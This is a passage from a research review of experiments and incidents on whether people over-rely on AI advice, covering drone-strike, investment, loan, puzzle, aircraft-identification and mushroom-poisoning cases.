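People who were unsure relied on the AI too little, moving only about eight points towards it when they should have moved much further. Those who were almost certain relied on it too much, because they moved 20 to 29 points when they should have moved only a little. However, the calculation assumes that people's first answers were accurate probabilities. If people who say "2.5%" are often wrong, a large correction is sensible. The averages also combine both groups, although Kovach and colleagues found that the groups behaved alike. They point out that there is no single rational answer for people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy without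 further assumptions about what those people believed.

People's response to the AI did not change over 160 rounds, which also counts against the idea that long experiments always cause over-reliance. Kovach and colleagues checked whether people followed the AI less after it contradicted an answer they were sure of. They found weak evidence of this on the next photograph, but it almost disappeared once they controlled for other factors.

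### Separating mistaken belief from blind deference

People act at least partly on their beliefs about an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who thought the AI was more likely to be right handed more decisions to it. But other evidence suggests that belief is not the whole explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When people were not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of their answers were right with the AI available and 75.9% without it. When they were paid for accuracy, they asked for its advice less and overrode it more often. Being paid doesn't show people how good an AI is, so a mistaken belief can't easily explain this difference in behavior, unless payment led people to check the advice and discover how bad it was.

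An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling what people believe about the adviser:

1. Participants practise the task with feedback, so that they learn how accurate they are.
2. The researchers truthfully tell some groups that the adviser is right 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the time, and tell another group nothing.
3. Everyone estimates the adviser's accuracy before the first trial and is paid for a good estimate.
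4. On each trial, participants give an answer and the probability that it is right, see the advice, and answer again.
5. A control group answers twice without advice.

If mistaken belief explains the drone result, people who know that the adviser is right half the time should almost stop switching. People told nothing about its accuracy should switch about as often as people told a figure close to the untold group's own estimate. If people defer blindly, they will keep switching to an adviser they rate at 50%, even when they think their own answer is 70% likely to be right.

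Kovach and colleagues came closest to this design, but their results don't show which explanation is right. Their AI was more accurate than nearly all participants, so following it was usually wise. Telling participants that it was right about 76% of the time also barely changed their beliefs about its overall accuracy. After the task, those who had been told this put the figure at 68.2% on average, and those who had been told nothing put it at 67.0%. With beliefs so similar, both explanations predict similar behaviour in the two groups.

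The crucial group is the people who know that the adviser is guessing. Suppose that people who know nothing about the adviser switch in 58% of disagreements, as the students in the drone study did, and that the control group changes its answers 2% of the time. If those who know it is guessing switch in 5% of disagreements, nearly all of the effect came from a mistaken belief that the adviser was accurate, and publishing its accuracy should prevent it. If they still switch in 30%, about half of the effect was deference that accuracy figures would not prevent.

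## Whether people defer more to AI than to a human adviser

People who keep switching to the answer of an adviser they know is guessing are deferring blindly, but they might defer to a human just as much. In studies comparing the two, participants have often followed AI advice no more closely than human advice, and sometimes less. People also underuse good AI advice, as participants did when judging ages from photographs in a study by Kovach and colleagues. On this view, the drone experiments, which used a robot adviser, measured how readily people take advice in general.

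### The missing human adviser

Holbrook and colleagues compared robots only with other robots. Students switched to the robot's answer in 58% of disagreements, but nobody knows how often they would have switched to a human partner who gave the same random answers. Based on the published data, students may defer to a robot more than to a person, less, or equally. The mushroom and pension experiments have the same gap, because all the advice in them came from an AI.

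A fair comparison requires identically worded advice from an AI and a human who seem equally competent. Some of the advice should be bad, because following the AI more closely than the human is not a mistake when the AI's advice is good.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets on advice in general, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested neither high nor low quality. The Korean pension savers moved 41% of the way towards the AI's portfolio. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but these figures give no reason to think the savers were unusually deferential.

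### Good and bad investment advice in Ontario

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the adviser and the quality of the advice. The commission, Ontario's investment regulator, ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. Across two waves, 7,771 Canadian adults divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash.

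Participants answered three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they might need the money. Their answers classed them as growth, balanced or conservative investors. They then received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. The suggestion was either sound for that type of investor or clearly unsound, such as telling a cautious person to put most of the money into shares.

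The researchers ran a second wave because, strangely, people in the first had followed unsound suggestions more closely than sound ones. The unsound suggestions had put 20% into cash and the sound ones 5%, and participants turned out to prefer holding about 20% in cash whatever the suggestion. Three months later, the researchers reran the unsound conditions with 5% in cash and added a group that received no suggestion. That group also put about 20% into cash.

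The main analysis combined the sound-advice groups from the first wave with the unsound-advice groups from the second. It measured how far each person's allocation was from the suggested one by adding up the squared differences for the three kinds of asset. People advised by the AI deviated 3.5% less than people advised by the human. People advised by the human with an AI tool deviated 8.9% less than those advised by the human alone and about 6% less than those advised by the AI. None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest had a p-value of 0.037, above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were making four comparisons.

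An imprecise study can miss a real difference, but this one was fairly large. If its comparison between AI and human was about as precise as the one with the 8.9% difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% less deviation under the AI to 5% more. That range is consistent with a modest preference either way, but not a large one.

#### What the unsound advice did

The table shows the average share of money that people put into equities, with all three advisers combined:

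| Type of investor | Sound suggestion | Chose after sound suggestion | Chose with no suggestion | Chose after unsound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 80% | 63% | 57% | 50% | 15% |
| Balanced | 60% | 47% | 41% | 35% | 20% |
| Conservative | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 75% |

Bad advice moved people in the wrong direction in every row. Conservative investors given the unsound suggestion put $2,000 more of their $20,000 into shares than those given no suggestion. They discounted the unsound suggestion more than the sound one, moving a quarter of the way towards it (10 of 40 percentage points), compared with nearly half of the way towards the sound one (7 of 15).

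The commission reports that people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. That figure overstates how well they recognised bad advice, because the sound suggestions were closer to what many people would have chosen anyway. Balanced investors who received no suggestion held an average of 41% in equities, 37% in fixed income and 22% in cash. That average is 70% closer to the sound suggestion than to the unsound one by the commission's measure.

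The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of bad advice depended on whether it came from the AI or a human. Compared with people who received sound advice from the human, those who received unsound advice from the AI reported slightly less trust in it, but those who received unsound advice from the human did not. If anything, participants were a little more suspicious of bad advice from the AI, but they followed it about as closely as bad advice from the human.

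This is good evidence that people don't defer much more to AI than to a human adviser in this setting, although no real money was at stake and Alex was a stranger described in a few lines. The commission suspects that people would defer more to a human adviser they knew than they did to Alex, which would put the AI at a disadvantage.

### Bank customers who preferred a banker's involvement

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with real money at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers recruited customers visiting two branches and showed them ten personal loans from a lending platform. Customers had €100 for each loan and decided whether to invest it, then saw advice on all ten loans and decided again. At least one in ten would receive the actual payoff from one of their decisions.

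The researchers trained the AI, a neural network, on about a million past loans. It correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time. For the combined human and AI advice, 27 of the bank's advisers judged loans alone, saw the network's risk assessment, and then gave a final recommendation. The researchers used the advisers' most common answer for each loan. Of the ten loans that customers saw, the AI and the advisers working with it each judged seven correctly.

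Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 learned that their advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI. The other 43 received the banker's advice without learning that an AI had contributed.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% of the time when it came from both the banker and the AI. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for customers' first decisions and other differences. It was 21.3 points for the riskier loans and 9.4 points for the others, though the 9.4-point gap was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker's involvement matters most when the investment is uncertain, but their standard errors suggest that the difference between the two gaps could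 easily be due to chance.

Customers who thought a banker alone had advised them followed the advice about as closely as those who knew AI was involved. Yang and colleagues caution that they had no purely human advice for comparison. This gap matters for judging the quality of the advice, but less for measuring deference, which depends on who people think is advising them.

Most of the advice was right, so customers who were reluctant to follow the AI lost money. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%. The exact figure is doubtful because they calculated it from logarithms, which give great weight to investments that lose nearly everything.

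The researchers then repeated the experiment online and analysed data from 87 people. This time both groups received identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases when a banker was involved and in 65% when the AI worked alone. The raw gap could be due to chance, but after adjustment it was 7.1 points and statistically significant. Because both groups were told the advice was equally accurate, this is some evidence of a bias in favour of humans. Participants' earlier guesses about each adviser's accuracy did not explain the gap. Among people who were less sure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement seems to have increased agreement with the advice partly by making them more comfortable relying on it.

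### An imagined stock market and a student game

A larger survey experiment had a similar result. For *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, Verdickt asked 3,600 people in the United States to imagine getting stock market advice from human experts, an AI, or humans working with an AI. People were generally less willing to follow the advice if an AI was involved at all. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI were more open to advice involving AI.

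Verdickt's participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation, so the survey may measure their opinion of AI more than their likely behaviour. The effect of combining a human with an AI also varies between the money experiments. The combination made people less willing to follow the advice in Verdickt's survey, and made no clear difference at the German bank compared with a banker alone. In Ontario, people followed the combined advice slightly more.

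The main evidence that people defer more to AI is an investment game run by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026) reports that their participants followed ChatGPT more often than human advice, even when the human was an expert. Voorter's own study, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, used a simplified version of the game. Participants saw a summary of another player's last three moves, received advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or another participant, and chose whether to trust the player. Each person received advice in 32 rounds, half with each label, and had to decide quickly in half of the rounds.

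Participants followed AI and human advice about equally often (p = 0.551), with or without time pressure. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.73 to 1.18, is consistent with a gap of up to about seven percentage points.

This result deserves very little weight. Voorter analysed 71 people, although he had calculated that he needed at least 104. Sixty-four were women, two-thirds were aged 18 or 19, and most people in the wider project were psychology students at the university. The task also left out the real interaction between players and replaced the expert with a fellow participant. The study is too small and too different from the original to overturn its finding or to establish that people treat the two advisers alike.

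| Study | Comparison | Which advice people followed more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klingbeil and colleagues | ChatGPT and a human expert | ChatGPT |
| Ontario Securities Commission | AI tool and a financial adviser | No clear difference |
| Yang and colleagues | AI and a banker working with AI | The banker's |
| Verdickt | AI and human experts | The experts' |
| Voorter | ChatGPT and another participant | No clear difference |

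### An older dispute

Researchers were getting conflicting results long before ChatGPT. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from a machine or a person. The students said they thought more highly of the machine, but when they made decisions, they were more likely to neglect its help than the person's. The researchers thought this was because people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's mistakes stand out.

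In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. This is known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people rely more on advice they think comes from an algorithm than on advice they think comes from a person, in tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph.

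### Whether people had seen the AI make mistakes

The simplest explanation for the conflict between the two findings is that Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People also seem to excuse human mistakes more readily than equivalent mistakes by an algorithm, according to work by Madhavan and Wiegmann cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

*Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (2024) tracked how people's reliance on an algorithm changed during games of rock-paper-scissors. Participants often relied too little on its recommendations, particularly if it had made errors early on. If its early predictions were right, they relied on it more and more. Rejecting the advice once also made people more likely to reject it again, so early errors could have a lasting effect.

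This helps explain why the high-stakes experiments found so much deference. Participants in the drone study never learned whether the robot had been right, and the investors in Klingbeil's game received advice in only one round, so neither group had a chance to develop an aversion.

But seeing mistakes can't explain the newer results on money. The German customers saw no outcomes before they made their final decisions, and Verdickt's participants only imagined their adviser, yet both groups favoured human involvement. The bank's customers knew the AI made mistakes because they learned its accuracy, but this can't explain their preference, since those who heard that a banker had worked with the AI learned its accuracy too.

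### How researchers described the advisers

An adviser's description matters even when no AI is involved. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. Information about the adviser's quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. Studies may therefore find appreciation of AI when they compare it with "another participant" and aversion when they compare it with "an expert", even if people feel the same about AI in both cases.

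In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students received advice from ChatGPT, other students or linguists when estimating how much of a fake news article a human had written. They relied more on both ChatGPT and the linguists than on other students. Without the linguists, the result would have looked like a simple case of algorithm appreciation.

How an AI is described also affects how much people trust it. Verdickt's participants were more likely to trust an AI described as using "ordinary least squares", a basic method of fitting a straight line to data, than one described as using "deep learning".

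However, descriptions do not explain why Klingbeil's study and Voorter's conflict. Voorter suggests that the human advisers may explain it, since his participants heard from a peer and Klingbeil's heard from an expert. But ChatGPT should look better next to a peer than next to an expert, and it did better against the expert. A more promising explanation is that Klingbeil's participants saw ChatGPT's reasoning along with its recommendation. They may have followed the recommendation partly because the text was persuasive, and not because it came from ChatGPT.

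### Whether the task looked like calculation

People may be less willing to trust a machine with judgement than with arithmetic. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites an influential 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, which found that people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks that seemed to need human insight.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to require attention to someone's individual circumstances. They tested this on 163 studies with 82,078 participants, using coders to rate each study on both conditions. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and otherwise favoured humans by 0.50.

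MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, gives predicting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI. In a 2025 press release, it also mentions forecasting stock trends, which is hard to reconcile with Verdickt's survey, where people preferred human experts on the stock market. Both of Qin's conditions also seem to hold in the bank experiment, but people still followed the advice more when a banker was involved. Predicting defaults from seven facts about a loan is a matter of calculation, and the advice was the same for every customer. In the online version, participants also expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time and the AI to be right close to 70% of the time.

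Perhaps people regard any decision about their own savings as personal, even if the calculation behind it is impersonal. The framework would then fit the money experiments but be harder to test, because researchers could call a task personal whenever people preferred a human adviser. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking participants how personal the task feels before showing them any advice.

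### What the averages imply for the drone experiments

Other recent meta-analyses also find a preference for humans on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person responded to a human and another to an AI, the human would get the more favourable response about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers 287 results and more than 119,000 people, also found a small but shrinking reluctance to accept AI. Experiments from ten years ago that found a dislike of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat it now.

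The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect", a preference for human advice over AI, among those who must decide.

These averages are evidence against the idea that people generally defer more to AI than to humans. They are weaker evidence about over-reliance, because many of the results concern which adviser people like or would choose, not what they do with wrong advice. Someone who prefers to ask a banker may still follow a chatbot's bad advice when no banker is available.

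The drone task also differs from the average task. People expect a machine to be good at remembering which symbol was on a photograph, and the task isn't personal, so according to Qin people should favour the robot. An effect of 0.27 standard deviations corresponds to multiplying the odds of following the advice by about 1.6. If this applied to the drone experiment, students who switched to the robot's answer in 58% of disagreements would have switched to a human partner's in about 46%. Having a machine as the adviser would then account for about 12 percentage points, and most of the switching would have happened anyway. The real figure could be quite different because Qin's average mixes preferences with behaviour, but an experimenter could measure it by repeating the drone task with a human partner who reads from the robot's script.

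## Whether high stakes, incentives and expertise reduce over-reliance

People may be more careful with a machine's advice when a mistake would have serious consequences for them or when they know the subject, even if they generally take it about as readily as a person's. Most of the experiments so far recruited ordinary people and put little or nothing at risk, so they may be a poor guide to how an officer would treat advice about a real strike. The most direct evidence on incentives comes from reasoning puzzles, and on expertise from a task in which people identified aircraft.

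### Imagined stakes, small payments and real danger

"High-stakes" experiments differ greatly in what actually happens to someone who gets an answer wrong:

| Experiment | What depended on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Drone strikes | Imagined deaths |
| Mushroom hunt in Linz | An imagined poisoning |
| $20,000 portfolio in Ontario | An imagined loss |
| Korean pensions | A real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won |
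| Loans at the German bank | For at least one customer in ten, the real payoff from one €100 decision |

None of these people were in danger. The drone participants said that they took the task seriously, but carelessness would have cost them nothing.

Small payments give people only a weak reason to check advice. Suppose that checking an answer raises the chance of getting it right from 50% to 80%. If a right answer earns 20 cents, the check is worth six cents on average, and many people would not spend a minute on it. If a mistake costs $1,000, the same check is worth $300. So someone who accepts bad advice when 20 cents is at stake might examine it closely when their savings depend on it. But real danger also brings fear, and often hurry, which could make checking harder.

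High stakes give people a reason to be accurate, but not necessarily to reject advice. A person who can't check an adviser and believes it is more accurate than they are should follow it however much is at stake. Payment can reduce over-reliance only if more effort helps people find the adviser's mistakes. It would not have helped the drone participants, who could no longer see the photographs, but it could help people solving a puzzle, who can find the answer by thinking harder.

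### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Their preprint, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven puzzles, usually with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) available in the survey to consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way.

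In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who had access to it got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They asked for its help on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The effect seems to have come entirely from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. If the published averages are correct, people must have got about 45% right on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, whatever it would have answered. The group with no chatbot scored almost the same.

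Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But they count every wrong answer that someone followed as surrender, and some people may have thought about the puzzle and still found the tempting answer convincing. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%.

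Access to the chatbot also raised people's average accuracy by five points, to about 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time. Being right half the time is no better than chance when there are two options, as in the drone task, but these puzzles had open-ended answers, and people working alone were right slightly less often than the chatbot. However, access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, more than the gain in accuracy justified.

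#### Payment and feedback together

The third experiment divided 450 online participants into two groups. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series.

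| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often. They still accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for.

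The table also shows that the paid group became much better at the puzzles without any help. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points in the unpaid group and 19 in the paid group. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment reduced the harm. The paid group could solve 64% of the puzzles alone, so they had more right answers to lose by accepting wrong ones. They averaged 63.3% with the chatbot available, because its good and bad advice roughly cancelled out.

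Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, so either could have produced the improvement. Feedback is a plausible cause because it shows people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers that it makes mistakes. Payment may matter too, since people who earned money for accuracy overrode bad AI advice more often in the experiment on willingness to say "I don't know". The first puzzle could help distinguish the two explanations because people answered it before receiving any feedback. A difference between the groups on that puzzle would have to come from the money or from knowing that feedback was coming.

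#### Time pressure

Emergencies often combine high stakes with little time. In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit hardly changed how often people consulted the chatbot (53.9% of puzzles without the limit and 49.9% with it) or how often they then followed its wrong answers (74.6% without and 72.3% with).

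When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, though, they found that time pressure increased reliance on wrong answers. Among people given a wrong answer, the odds of following it rather than correcting it were about three times as high under time pressure. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Time pressure also left people less able to fix a mistake when they suspected one, and they corrected only 6.2% of the wrong answers.

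In the pooled results, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. A similar difference on a two-minute reasoning test was associated with 63% lower odds. Reasoning ability therefore offered some protection on reasoning puzzles, but expertise in medicine, lending or mushrooms is a different kind of ability.

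### Whether knowing about AI helps

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to use it appropriately. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

They tested the idea on about 9,000 adults from nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, using the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to cadets. After the practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

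The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining factual knowledge, familiarity with the subject and experience with the technology. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice in 20% of cases. The figure rises to 25% for people with middle scores and falls to 16% for those with the highest score.

The fall in switching at high background scores is less certain than it looks. If *b* is the background score, the model adds 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² to the logarithm of the odds of switching. Starting from 20% at *b* = 0, this gives 25% at *b* = 0.42 and 16% at *b* = 1. But the highest score anyone got was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as at *b* = 0. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, so the falling part of the curve depends on relatively few people. Only 25 participants answered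 both factual questions about AI correctly.

The switching rates of 20%, 25% and 16% also don't measure over-reliance alone, because they include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. They also count rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Across all rounds with advice from either source, people switched 23% of the time. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so people reversed at most about 46% of the answers it contradicted, compared with 58% and 67% in the drone experiments.

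The paper's appendix contains a better sign that AI knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

People who were better at the task also switched less often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This is sensible, since the feedback in practice had shown people how good they were.

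### Cadets, officers and flight crews

Kahn and colleagues estimated that a young member of the public had an 18.2% chance of switching to an AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, compared with 8.3% for their 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. This suggests that the public and military personnel differ on this task. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel because there was no reason to expect such a difference.

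Cadets might have achieved this by ignoring all advice, good and bad. Kahn and colleagues' count of rejected right advice can help to rule this out, if it includes everyone who received right advice and kept their first answer, as it seems to. Assuming that half of the advice was right, the number of helpful switches follows by subtraction:

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
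| Switched to a wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| Switched to a right answer (estimate) | 78 | 29 |
| Change in accuracy (estimate) | −4.1 points | +1.7 points |

By this estimate, the advice harmed the public and made little difference to the cadets. The cadets' small gain could easily be due to chance, but they don't seem to have avoided bad advice by rejecting all the good advice too.

The obvious explanation is that they were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following random advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a clear difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't fully account for it.

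Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases against 4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Noticing the description didn't help in this experiment, because it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but it could help a great deal with a real system.

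Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. The public sample came from nine countries and was mostly female, while the cadets were mostly male and all attended one American academy. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also still students, and the test put no aircraft in danger.

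#### People already in service

Researchers have often used civilians to study military teams because soldiers are hard to recruit. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, which ran the same experiment on a civilian and a military sample, warns that civilian results may not apply to the military. It cites an earlier comparison in which soldiers were on average more cooperative and trusting than civilians. So military training doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical of a partner, and it may make them more trusting if they see the AI as a teammate.

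Studies of officers sometimes measure their attitudes instead of their decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to find out what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies several features of a described system at once to see which ones change people's opinions. This can show what makes an AI seem trustworthy to a senior officer, but not whether the officer would follow its advice when that advice was wrong.

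The Israeli targeting study comes closer to real work. Its participants were most reluctant to use the algorithm when a strike would cause high collateral damage, which suggests that grave consequences make trained people more cautious. However, they may have been reluctant to harm civilians regardless of who recommended the strike. The reluctance may also have been a mistake in cases where the algorithm was right. Adding explanations reduced the reluctance, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security.

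Experience doesn't always prevent over-reliance. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues and others used a paper checklist. When the information was wrong, the crews with automated cues followed it more often, and they talked to each other less before deciding. Having at least two people who could notice a mistake is a weaker safeguard if everyone assumes the machine has already checked.

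### Professionals in finance and food

The Korean savers, the Canadian adults and the German bank's customers were all amateurs making decisions about money. A professional analyst might spot bad investment advice more easily, or might examine it less because they are used to relying on models. The German bank's own advisers judged loans before and after seeing the AI's assessment, which is the right design for measuring professional reliance. However, the researchers used the advisers mainly to produce recommendations for customers.

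In the first Linz experiment, greater knowledge of mushrooms made no detectable difference. This doesn't show that expertise is useless, because the experiment compared members of the public, and knowing some facts about mushrooms is very different from having picked them for 20 years. An experienced forager might also refuse to eat any mushroom based on a photograph, in which case the app's advice would make no difference.

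### Testing trained people when mistakes matter

A convincing experiment would give professionals and novices the same cases in the same period. It would also include groups that get no advice and groups that get advice from a person, both of which the drone study lacked. To find out why incentives help, researchers would have to test payment alone, feedback alone, both and neither. They could then raise the payment from a few cents to a sum that a professional would care about.

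The AI's error rate is a harder problem, because advice that is wrong half the time gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but few organisations would buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experts who catch an AI's frequent mistakes in a study might therefore miss the rare mistakes of a more accurate system.

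Studies also need to be very large when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose that novices accept 18% of wrong recommendations and professionals accept 8%, as in the aircraft task. Researchers would need about 180 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That takes 360 decisions per group if the AI is wrong half the time, and 9,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Even more decisions are needed if each person makes many of them, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

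To test whether mortal risk makes people more careful without endangering anyone, researchers could study decisions that professionals already make and put a safeguard between the decision and its consequences. A bank could mix old loans with known outcomes into its staff's ordinary work without saying which ones they were. Foragers could search a real forest with an app, and a mycologist could check what they picked before anyone cooked it.

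## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Accidents involve the real danger that experiments leave out. But nobody records what the victims thought before they saw the advice, and there is no control group, so it takes some care to tell whether over-trust had anything to do with the accident. A reasonable test is to call an incident over-trust only if three things are true:

1. The system was wrong.
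2. A person saw its output and acted on it.
3. A check within that person's reach would have shown the error.

The first two conditions exclude accidents in which an AI was present but misled nobody. The third addresses the objection that following wrong advice can be reasonable. That objection is much weaker when the person could have asked an expert and didn't.

Even an incident that meets all three conditions is better evidence of reliance than of trust, since the person may have been in too much of a hurry to check. Incidents also can't be used to estimate how common over-trust is, because people who follow a right answer or ignore a wrong one don't make the news.

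### Mushroom poisonings

Minval Politika's *Нейросеть посоветовала японскому пенсионеру съесть ядовитые грибы* ("AI advised a Japanese pensioner to eat poisonous mushrooms") describes the case that fits best, relaying a story from Japan Today. A 70-year-old man in Nara prefecture picked what he took to be shiitake and oyster mushrooms. He went to a botanical garden for a second opinion, but the staff were busy and he didn't want to wait, so he sent photographs to a chatbot, which told him the mushrooms were safe. He was vomiting half an hour after eating them, but soon recovered. The mushrooms were *Omphalotus japonicus*, a poisonous species that people often confuse with edible ones.

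If this account is accurate, the chatbot was wrong, the man acted on its answer, and the check he had first wanted would probably have shown the error. Impatience partly explains why he skipped that check. But he knew the mushrooms needed checking and accepted the chatbot's answer in place of an expert's, which suggests that he trusted it a good deal. He also already thought the mushrooms were edible before he asked, so he might have eaten them anyway.

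*Mushrooming Risk*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which wants companies to be liable for such harm, describes several American cases. In 2015 a family of four in Oregon went to hospital after eating mushrooms that an app had reportedly misidentified as edible. In 2022 a man in Ohio needed emergency treatment for the same reason, after eating a deadly *Amanita* from his back yard. He told a newspaper that he would not have picked the mushrooms without his phone. His statement is unusually good evidence that the output changed what someone did, although someone in his position has a motive to blame the app. He later told CNN that he had refused to believe the app when it labelled some other mushrooms edible.

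The same report quotes Jack Gilbert, who helps run a mushroom identification group on Facebook. A friend of his photographed some mushrooms with Google Lens, an image search tool, which identified them as parasol mushrooms and rated them "choice edible". They were *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, also known as the vomiter. The friend and their spouse ate a whole panful and were ill for hours. The friend had a better check available than most people do, because Gilbert identifies mushrooms as a hobby. But Gilbert told the story as a warning against apps, and no medical record supports it.

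#### What the app in Wuhan showed

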